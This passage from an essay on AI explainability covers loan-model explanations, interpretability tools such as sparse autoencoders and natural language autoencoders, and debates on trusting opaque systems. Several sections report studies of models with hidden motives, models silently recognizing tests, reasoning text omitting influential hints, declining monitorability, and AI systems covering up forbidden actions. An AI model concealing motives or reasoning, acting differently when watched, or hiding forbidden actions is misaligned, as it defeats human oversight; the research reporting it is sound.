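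Unexplained cases are an important gap for a domain expert, because the officer has to judge the model for all kinds of applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues partly address this with a procedure that picks a small set of cases whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible. Plausible but unfaithful explanations are harder to guard against, as the experiment with doctors and X-ray heat maps showed.

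Ana needs an explanation that is accurate close to her own application, where Burger's simple models did worst. She also needs to know whether there were other reasons for the refusal, but she doesn't need to know how the forest treats people unlike her. The explanation has to make sense to her too. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation can match the model and still mean nothing to the person who receives it.

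A local explanation can also become inaccurate when Ana plans to change several features. If her risk were the product of two features, x₁ and x₂, and she started at (1, 3), the explanation would show that lowering x₁ by half a unit reduces the result by 1.5. If she first lowered x₂ to 1, the same step would reduce it by only 0.5. She would need a new explanation after every change, or the bank could rerun the forest with all the changes she plans.

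## Partial transparency in large language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, passes them through dozens of layers, and computes a probability for every possible next token. LIME would use only the inputs and outputs of this process. Developers can also record the lists of numbers inside the network, called activations, and change them during a run to see how the output responds. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use such experiments to work out what the parts of a network do.

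### Features and how researchers find them

Early studies of single neurons, units like the 400 in the hidden layers of the bank's network, found many that responded to things with no apparent connection, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field concluded that networks use the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts, and began to look for directions in the activations instead.

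A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, like those Schut and colleagues used for AlphaZero's chess concepts. If the activation is (0.5, 2, 1) and the direction is (0, 0.8, 0.6), the direction's strength is 0.5 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Researchers call a direction a feature if it stands for something, such as Texas or an apology. These features differ from the input features of a loan model, which people choose and name before training.

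To find features, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large learned collection:

activation ≈ a₁ × direction₁ + a₂ × direction₂ + …

For any one activation, nearly all the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on are zero. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this training rewards directions that people can understand. A person or another model has to label each direction afterward by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. A label can predict those texts well and still be wrong. For example, a direction labeled "contracts" might actually respond to numbered clauses, and nobody would notice until they tested it on other numbered text, such as a recipe.

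The Jacobian lens, a newer tool, measures how small changes in the activations at one layer affect what comes later, and averages the results over many positions in many texts. This gives each layer one fixed conversion from an activation to the words for the concepts it represents, without a learned collection of directions. Some positions add mostly noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that filters out much of this noise and more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

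### From Dallas to Austin

A circuit is a set of features together with their effects on one another. The example that Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model could have reached "Austin" in two steps, through Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between the two cities. The researchers investigated this as follows:

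1. They trained a replacement model, which imitates the original but has readable features in place of neurons.
2. They ran the question and drew a graph of which features contributed to which. A Texas feature became active before the model produced "Austin".
3. They treated the graph as a hypothesis. If it was right, changing the Texas step should change the answer.
4. They went back to the original model, suppressed the Texas feature and put in one for California.
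5. The model answered "Sacramento".

If the Texas feature had played no part in producing the answer, the swap would have left the answer unchanged. The result is much better evidence than a plausible heat map, because the experiment could have shown the explanation to be wrong.

The method often fails. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In the companion methods paper, by Ameisen and colleagues, the best replacement model for a small research model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections for the difference, but they can't explain those corrections.

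Šekrst and Geld point out that the replacement could match the original's outputs and still work differently inside, as in Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations, so a circuit in it may have no counterpart in the original. Even a better match wouldn't solve this problem. The Sacramento test reduces it, since the answer came from the original model, but the features the researchers changed still belonged to the replacement.

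A smaller Anthropic study by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, shows how much of one behavior a single feature can account for. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions it was given. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm, it answered 62 correctly (48.1%).

The explanation involves attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text. A head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and takes the most information from the positions that match best. Goel and colleagues found that features for harm in the keys interacted with a refusal feature in the query to weaken the match with the correct answer. Turning down that refusal feature raised accuracy to 93% (120 questions) and made up for 58 of the 67 lost answers. A model that deliberately picked the wrong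 answer every time would have scored close to zero, so the result fits better with a model that loses track of the right answer.

Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The results also cover only one of the model's many behaviors, in one question format.

### Turning activity into text

Feature graphs take a trained researcher a long time to read. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes activations in English. It uses two extra copies of the language model (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards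 both copies when the recreated activation is close to the original.

The usual score for this round trip is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance between the original and recreated activations) / (average squared distance between the original activations and their mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean would score 0. Šekrst and Geld give scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs of three Claude models. Each NLA reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

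In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used other methods to check several of the descriptions that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) gave of a model's activations. At the line break of a couplet, the NLA described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the resulting activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

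Researchers have also used the tool to investigate a real fault, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

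In another test, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and had AI agents try to find it. Agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA helped a lot, but someone relying on these agents would still miss the motive at least 85% of the time.

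### Descriptions that identify without explaining

NLA descriptions also contain made-up claims, such as that a text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a set of experiments on a small open model, reports that claims by the Opus 4.6 NLA were plausible 64% of the time when they concerned the theme of the text, 28% for a person or thing in it, and 24% for a detail. Anthropic's staff read the descriptions for their themes and try to confirm findings with other methods.

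Šekrst and Geld argue that the training itself allows such errors. Someone can find a stranger in a crowd from the description "the man in the red hat, who is a dentist" even if the man is a plumber, because the hat identifies him. Similarly, a reconstructor can recover an activation from a few accurate words even if the description is wrong about the activation's role. They accept that wording matters, since changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the result. But the score depends on how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, and false words can also produce a close match.

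The training of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts from guesses by Claude about what a model might be "thinking" as it reads a text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes one NLA for which the experimenters told Claude to write nonsense instead. Given a text about a Latin American textile craft, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After training, 99.3% of this NLA's claims were implausible, yet its fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal NLA.

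The normal NLA wasn't much better. Only 7.6% of its claims were plausible, down from 21% before the final stage of training. This may be because nearly all the useful information is in the last paragraph of each description, which usually quotes the last word of the text correctly. The Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem for large models. But its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of the NLA trained on nonsense, so a high FVE doesn't guarantee true descriptions.

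More training doesn't reliably improve descriptions of a model's activations. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that longer training makes descriptions more useful for predicting what a model will do but also adds unsupported details. In Chen's alternative method, the description has to narrow down a range of possible activations rather than recreate one. This kept the benefits and slowed the increase in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can reveal a model's hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled it, and detect when it silently makes something up. Their NLAs improved on every test early in training, but long training made some results worse. NLAs that could use several layers and positions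 at once did better and produced fewer false claims.

### Whether the parts add up

Identifying a circuit for Texas or a refusal feature makes a model partially transparent. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook doubt that collecting such pieces is enough. They argue that a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers explain separate aspects of a system with separate methods, doesn't show how the trained system works as a whole, and that society needs that understanding to make AI safe.

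Ana's bank illustrates their complaint. One analyst might study how the forest uses debts, another job history and a third savings. Even if all three reports were correct, a credit officer who had read them still wouldn't know what the forest does with an applicant who has high debts, a new job and large savings.

Kästner and Crook recommend mechanistic interpretability as the way to understand a whole model, provided that researchers coordinate their experiments as biologists do when they work out how an organism's parts function together. Mechanistic researchers would mostly agree that findings about a model's parts can be combined into an account of the whole, but whether anyone can do this for a model of useful size remains in dispute.

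Researchers have so far assembled complete explanations only for tiny models. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks that researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, trained to carry out simple algorithms. The largest one they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. The bank's network has more than 100 times as many, and the largest language models have trillions. Hilton's standard for full understanding is much higher than a rough system-level explanation requires. He thinks the field has spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complex models and too much on partly understanding enormous ones.

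### Cammarata's case for legible neurons

The most optimistic recent argument comes from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped discover some of the puzzling neurons. In October 2026, his *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its most famous evidence. He returned to InceptionV1, the image network with the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

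Cammarata blames the network's messy final layers on ordinary design faults and poor tools. He trained an improved version of the same size on the same data and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for particular kinds, but these didn't mix unrelated things.

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he appears to count each direction, or "pole", separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons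 interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary. The percentages depend on judgments like this about what counts as one job, and on how heavily to weight weak activity. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

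Later work partly supports Cammarata. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, finds that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". Cammarata is a coauthor, so the more independent check is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a research program at Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

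*Media Monitor* reports criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who sees the essay as little more than a hunch, and from Hilton, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because the two measure different things. Someone can know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little of what they compute together.

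People can read each question in the bank's forest without being able to explain the forest as a whole, and large language models have the same gap. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of the kind that Cammarata studies. Reading a label for each of their poles, at ten seconds a label, would take more than a year nonstop, and 2% to 4% of the poles would still be unexplained. Shone and Dunlap also report that models spread individual facts over many neurons, so a reader couldn't find a fact by looking up a single neuron.

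Cammarata argues that researchers can now follow data through the neurons themselves and have AI agents test explanations on a huge scale. This could produce an accurate account of a whole network. But it would be a system-level explanation only if people could understand it, so the agents would also have to find a description much shorter than their own notes.

### Changes of aim at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

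Two leading interpretability teams have stopped making complete explanation their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on December 1, 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now picks problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and suit its particular skills, and it measures its progress with experiments. Under this approach, a method that catches a model misbehaving is a success even if nobody can explain most of the model.

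Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main focus had been a long-term program "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". The team now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of studying models at different levels of detail. It changed focus partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning a model's activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its products, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

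Lindsey's other reasons concern the demand for explanations. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. They can often find the cause of one incident without explaining the whole model.

These decisions are evidence about what experienced researchers expect to achieve soon. Cammarata's essay appeared less than two months before Lindsey's update. The decisions don't refute it, because a team can believe complete explanation is possible and still have more urgent work.

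### What users see, and how far to believe it

Users of a commercial language model see its answer and may also see the reasoning text it wrote beforehand, or a summary of that text. The experiment with exam answers did not establish whether reasoning text describes what the model computed. Only the developer can record a commercial model's activations. Outsiders with the skill and hardware can record those of open-weight models, and Anthropic has released NLAs for several of these models, with an online demonstration.

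Researchers have tested in several ways whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In one test, cited by Šekrst and Geld, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or put mistakes in it and found that the answer often stayed the same. In those cases, the answer can't have depended on the written steps.

Another way to test whether a model's reasoning text reveals what influenced its answer is to plant a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning text of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and that of DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, a user reading the text would have seen an argument for the answer that omitted the hint that had changed it.

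Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with its circuits. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is correct but isn't the method it had used.

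These models are now old, and newer ones may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could get worse as AI develops.

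Descriptions produced by Anthropic's NLAs can show some of what a model's text omits. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude recognized it was being tested, though its text never mentioned this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, they showed such signs on 26% of problems. The figure was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

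The contrast with ordinary conversations suggests that the NLA detects something real. The signs also became less frequent when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, as they had expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they note that a state that only registers artificial wording or a benchmark's format would pass the same checks, so the evidence doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested. They add that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden motives and deception, where people most want to use the tool.

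A model's reasoning text is still worth reading. If a model gets a long calculation right only when it writes out the steps, it is presumably using what it writes. The text can also reveal a bad plan, and if it describes cheating, that is a good reason to investigate. The absence of visible problems in the text is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### What a doctor or lawyer can use

Suppose a doctor asks a language model about a patient, and it recommends stopping one of the patient's drugs. The doctor would need a specialist to interpret a graph of the model's features. An NLA might instead produce a sentence such as "the patient's kidneys are failing, so this drug is dangerous", which the doctor can read immediately. The doctor can check the patient's kidney function in the records and knows whether the drug is dangerous for such patients, but this doesn't show that the model's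 advice depended on the patient's kidneys.

The doctor would also care most about details, which NLAs get wrong most often. Knowing that an activation concerns kidney disease is useful, but a treatment may depend on a particular test result or dose, and the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about details were plausible only 24% of the time. A fluent sentence in medical language could also win a doctor's trust without being faithful, as the well-placed heat maps did in Han and colleagues' experiment.

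A lawyer may gain more from ordinary reasoning text. If the text includes an argument that a lease is void, with a citation to a statute, the lawyer can read the statute and judge the argument. The argument can be sound even if the model reached its conclusion some other way. But the lawyer can't infer from one good argument that the next answer will be reliable. The lawyer's mention of representing the tenant may have biased the model toward that conclusion.

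The lawyer can check the reasoning text for omissions without seeing inside the model, by asking the same question again as if representing the landlord. If the conclusion changes with the client, the reasoning text left out something important. The lawyer should repeat both versions several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. A doctor could similarly remove a colleague's suggested diagnosis from the notes and ask again. This gives only a local explanation, but it tests the model's behavior instead of relying on the reasoning text.

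*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a research agenda for letting domain experts ask about a model's behavior in their own terms, receive explanations that draw on their expertise, and order specific corrections without knowing how the model works internally. The hardest step is probably translating the model's workings into the experts' terms, since an explanation in a doctor's vocabulary is useful only if it is also true of the model.

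For now, a doctor would get more from these tools by working with a machine-learning expert. The expert could suppress the feature that seems to stand for kidney disease and see whether the recommendation changes, as in the Texas and California example. If it does, the doctor could judge whether the dependence makes medical sense or comes from how hospitals treated past patients, as in the asthma example. Many users will benefit from these tools without seeing them, as they did when Anthropic's researchers traced the answers in the wrong language to faulty training data.

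## Whether partial transparency is enough

A bank that can explain one refusal, or a hospital that can test whether a recommendation depends on kidney disease, knows something useful about its model without being able to explain the whole of it. The case for trying to learn more has three premises:

1. What a partial explanation leaves out can matter to somebody.
2. Tests of the model's past performance don't always reveal it.
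3. People can get more transparency at an acceptable cost.

All three have to hold for the same gap in the same model. If Ana's bank doesn't know why its forest uses certain questions, but those questions hardly affect any score, nobody has much reason to find out. When all three hold, somebody has a good reason to look for a better explanation, but that doesn't mean the bank should stop using the model until it finds one. People on both sides of the debate sometimes confuse these two issues.

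### Errors that come from the system itself

Creel uses the word "artifact" for a result that a system's designers neither expected nor wanted. Looking for artifacts is mainly the work of programmers and machine-learning experts, but they often need a domain expert to tell them whether a strange result is a fault or a discovery.

At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, detectors register about 600 million collisions a second, and sorting algorithms discard all but about 100 of them. Some physicists have considered using deep learning for this job. Creel reports that others called the idea "a nightmare" because they want to be able to check and understand the algorithm that discards the rest. Testing a network on familiar collisions would show how often it keeps the ones physicists already find interesting, but not whether it discards a kind that nobody has described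 yet, and physicists couldn't check later because the discarded data are gone. Ana's bank has a milder version of this problem. It never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't tell from its records of past loans how many refusals were mistakes.

An average can also hide an error. Suppose 200 of the bank's 10,000 test loans went to self-employed people, and the neural network's predictions are wrong for half of them but only 9% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 90.2%. If the error rate for the self-employed were also 9%, accuracy would be 91%, so the problem lowers overall accuracy by less than one point. The bank could find the problem by testing self-employed borrowers separately, but only if somebody thought to do so. If an explanation showed that the network counts irregular income against applicants, the bank would know to test borrowers with irregular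 incomes.

Even a person who understands the whole computation can't see some errors. Creel mentions risk scores that courts base partly on prior arrests. If police are more likely to arrest people of one race than another for the same crime, the scores inherit that bias. The scores will probably look accurate when tested against later arrests, because those arrests have the same bias. To detect the problem, a person would need to know how the police collected the data, which even a perfect account of the algorithm wouldn't explain.

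### Performance in new conditions

A doctor who wants to use a model in a different hospital, or a credit officer who expects a recession, needs to know whether the patterns the model relies on will still hold. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a case in cosmology where they did not. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained models to estimate the density of matter in a universe, using 2,000 simulated universes and about a million galaxies. A model could estimate the density from a single galaxy to within about 10%. But models trained on one family of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. It's hard to tell what each network had learned, so it's hard to say which, if either, would work on real galaxies.

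The researchers found this failure through a test rather than an explanation, but they could run the test only because they had a second family of simulations. The bank cannot test its network on a second economy. A credit officer who knew that the network relied heavily on long employment could at least foresee trouble if a large local employer closed. In the pneumonia case, using the dangerous asthma pattern would even have improved a model's score on the usual accuracy test.

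### Learning about the world and repairing the model

Scientists often want more from a model than correct predictions. Creel gives the example of Ray Fair's 1978 model of US elections, which predicts that the party in power will win when the economy is strong. Later researchers found the correlation fairly robust but didn't regard it as a satisfying theory, because it left out the process that connects the economy to votes. A campaign manager might not care about that process, but it is what a political scientist most wants to understand.

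*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* explains that the philosopher Emily Sullivan blames "link uncertainty", rather than opacity, for preventing understanding. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. If astronomers already know that asteroids leave streaks on photographs, they can learn about asteroids from a program that finds streaks, even if they don't know how it finds them. Her argument is convincing when the link is already known. But when a network has found a new pattern, scientists can't gather evidence about the pattern until somebody has identified it.

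People who have to repair a model, by contrast, usually know from a test that something is wrong, but they don't know the cause. Several recent climate models gave values outside the consensus range for equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) notes that finding out why is difficult. O'Loughlin, who thinks climate scientists are better at such diagnoses than Lenhard and Winsberg allow, suggests that they state in advance which errors they expect and compile an "error repertoire" to consult when a model next goes wrong. That wouldn't explain a whole climate model, but it would be an improvement and take little effort.

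### Justifying a decision to the person affected

Ana, as a decision subject, wants to know whether the bank treated her reasonably. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that an explanation can often settle this if it resembles the reasons people give for their own actions and tracks how the system behaves. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win, without thinking about its circuits. The bank might similarly tell Ana that it wants borrowers who will repay and that it takes heavy debts as a sign that they won't.

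Zerilli accepts that such an explanation may be incomplete, and sometimes unrealistic about how the system computes its answer. That is often good enough for Ana's purpose, unless the explanation omits something that would change her mind, such as her score also depending on her neighborhood. The requirement to track the system's behavior gives some protection against this. An explanation that mentions only debts implies that an otherwise identical applicant across town would get the same score. The bank can check this by changing the address, but it first has to suspect that the address matters.

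### Giving up the demand for transparency

Some philosophers think that scientists should stop expecting their most complex simulations to be transparent. Humphreys wrote in 2004 that where nobody can remove the opacity, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science." He recommended improving simulations by trial and error while treating the path from equations to results as a black box. Lenhard and Winsberg went further in 2010. They held that, for some complex climate models, no method could provide the kind of understanding they had in mind, and they expected rival models to keep producing different forecasts.

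Where a full explanation really is impossible, the argument for accepting partial transparency is hard to resist. A weather service that refused to use any simulation its staff couldn't follow would have no forecasts to broadcast. Looking for an explanation that no one can have is also a waste of time, however valuable it would have been.

Creel replies that these philosophers gave up on all transparency because particular kinds were unattainable. People can instead work out which kind a task requires and pursue that one, even if they can't get the others. For example, physicists have used visualization to describe what an otherwise opaque classifier of particle collisions responds to, without reconstructing its individual decisions. Creel also points out that researchers have written more than 20,000 papers about transparency and related topics, which shows that they want it but not that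 they are right to. The better reason to want it is that partial knowledge has helped people find faults, such as the coding errors in cosmology software.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Someone can stop insisting on transparency, as Humphreys advises, and still look for it. Lenhard and Winsberg are pessimistic about working out how much each sub-model contributes to a climate model's success, but a team that can't do that may still be able to find a bug.

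### Trusting a process because it is reliable

Durán and Formanek argued in 2018 that people can be justified in trusting a simulation they can't survey if the process behind it is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism. Durán extends the current version of this view to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency* (2026). Under this version, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. The person doesn't need to know how the system works, much as a biologist can rely on a microscope without knowing optics.

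Durán's main example is BenevolentAI's software, which researchers used to search for Covid-19 treatments. It led them to baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Someone who wanted transparency would study the software's map of drugs, genes and diseases, which shows baricitinib acting on a protein involved in the virus's entry into cells. A reliabilist would ask how well the software performs technically, whether its makers followed good scientific practice, and how the research community has assessed it.

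This requires more than a high test score, as another of Durán's examples shows. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954, meaning that it ranked a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's about 95% of the time. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the first result was not due to overfitting. Durán still rightly judges the system unreliable, because the shuffling shows only that the real labels correlated with some pattern in the photographs, and that pattern might have been that one group smiled less.

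Durán suggests that transparency could have justified belief in this classifier, since it would show which facial traits led to each label. That seems unfair, because a person who learned that the network relied on the curve of the mouth would have an excellent reason to reject it, a reason the test score alone did not provide.

Reliabilists also have to say which cases "most of the time" covers. The bank's network could be reliable for employees and unreliable for the self-employed, so its overall reliability wouldn't show a self-employed applicant whether to trust its decision. More tests can find where the network stops being reliable, but they are much easier to choose if the testers know something about what information it uses.

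### Aspirin and lithium

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that if a black box diagnoses a disease more accurately than a model doctors can follow, choosing the simpler model on principle will lead to avoidable deaths. He noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Clinical results justified both drugs, while relying on explanations has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false.

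Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that a preference for interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice". They answer in part that clinicians may prefer such models to more accurate black boxes. That matters because a diagnosis helps only if somebody acts on it. Suppose doctors alone would catch 80 of 100 tumors, a black box 95 and an interpretable model 92. If doctors follow the black box in 60% of cases and the interpretable model in 90%, they will catch 89 tumors with the black box and about 91 with the interpretable model. If the accuracy gap were large enough, or doctors were less reluctant to follow the black box, they would catch more tumors with the black box.

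London's examples are a strong argument against requiring an explanation before anyone may use a treatment or a model, but a much weaker one against looking for an explanation. Pharmacologists kept studying aspirin while doctors prescribed it, and eventually found out how it works. Testing can also harm patients. London wants hospitals to test a system in practice before they rely on it. A trial in which the pneumonia model decided whom to admit might well have exposed the asthma pattern, but only by sending asthmatics home, whereas the project's doctors recognized the danger by reading one rule.

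### Asking more of machines than of people

Human decisions are often opaque too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) collects evidence that people don't know, or don't say, the real reasons for their decisions. It quotes a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to lend to a well-groomed applicant than to "an unshaven, dishevelled bloke". A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then search for precedents to support it. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a judge's opinion of whether a witness was believable.

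Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the transparency people demand should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. They support some legal right to an explanation, but object to the idea that a good explanation must describe a network's internals, since nobody expects judges to explain their decisions by describing their own neurons. They would rather have an insurer tell a driver, for example, that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

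The public may be suspicious of algorithms partly because people wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions, an explanation Young (2022) attributes to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. This might explain why people ask more of machines, but it doesn't show whether they should.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, thinks AI should be held to a higher standard of transparency than people. He grants that AI can be as transparent as people are, but denies that this is transparent enough. He argues that the hidden part of human thinking evolved slowly and is much the same in everyone, so people have long experience of its effects. AI systems change quickly, differ in their data and goals, and may discriminate in ways that nobody has seen before. Hill also calls human opacity safe, which is too generous given the harm hidden prejudice has done, but his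 point about experience is good. Regulators know to ask whether a loan officer is biased against foreigners, but they might not think to ask whether a network penalizes people who fill in the form late at night. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, in two kinds of situation.

A simpler reason to ask more of a machine is that it can often provide more. The bank can rerun its forest on Ana's application with a different address as many times as it likes, but it can't make a loan officer forget her and meet her again. Zerilli and colleagues accepted that a double standard would probably be justified where machines could do much better than people, but wrote that they knew of nobody who had argued this about transparency. The argument seems easy to make for questions that a rerun can answer.

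### Black hole imaging

Astronomers have tried both approaches on the same subject. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes, chiefly M87*, in the galaxy M87, and Sagittarius A*, at the center of our own. The telescopes capture only a sparse sample of the signal, and many images would fit it, so imaging programs fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that brightness changes smoothly. The work is slow, and the 2019 image of M87* used data from 2017, while the next one, from 2018 data, came out in 2024. Machine learning could speed this up, particularly if new telescopes add much more data.

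*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, published in July 2026, largely takes the reliabilist side. It proposes four conditions for trusting an opaque method:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities.
2. Researchers track the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They have tested the method in conditions that other methods have already explored.
4. In new conditions, its results agree with those of independent methods.

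The first three conditions are enough for monitoring the same black holes at the same resolution, and the fourth is for going beyond that. According to the paper, there is little reason to push for explainable or interpretable methods where the conditions hold.

Its model case is a search for asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. After 11,482 volunteers identified 1,488 trails, researchers trained a program on the results. The program then found 2,487 more candidates, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them, or about 68%. Nobody had to know how the program recognized a trail, because an astronomer could check each picture. This is close to an ideal case for a black box, whereas a bank can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

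Sagittarius A* is a much worse case. To interpret its image, astronomers compare it with simulations of hot, magnetized gas around a black hole. People wrote these simulations from known physics, without machine learning. The astronomers checked them against 11 observed properties, such as the source's size and how much its brightness varies. None matched all 11, though two of the standard simulations matched the nine that don't concern variability. Six simulations with less usual assumptions passed every check at first, but each failed at least one when run for longer. The astronomers know how well the simulations perform, but they need to know what to change, and they can't tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the numerical methods are at fault. The paper calls this opacity "quite worrisome" and says that scientists should open this particular black box.

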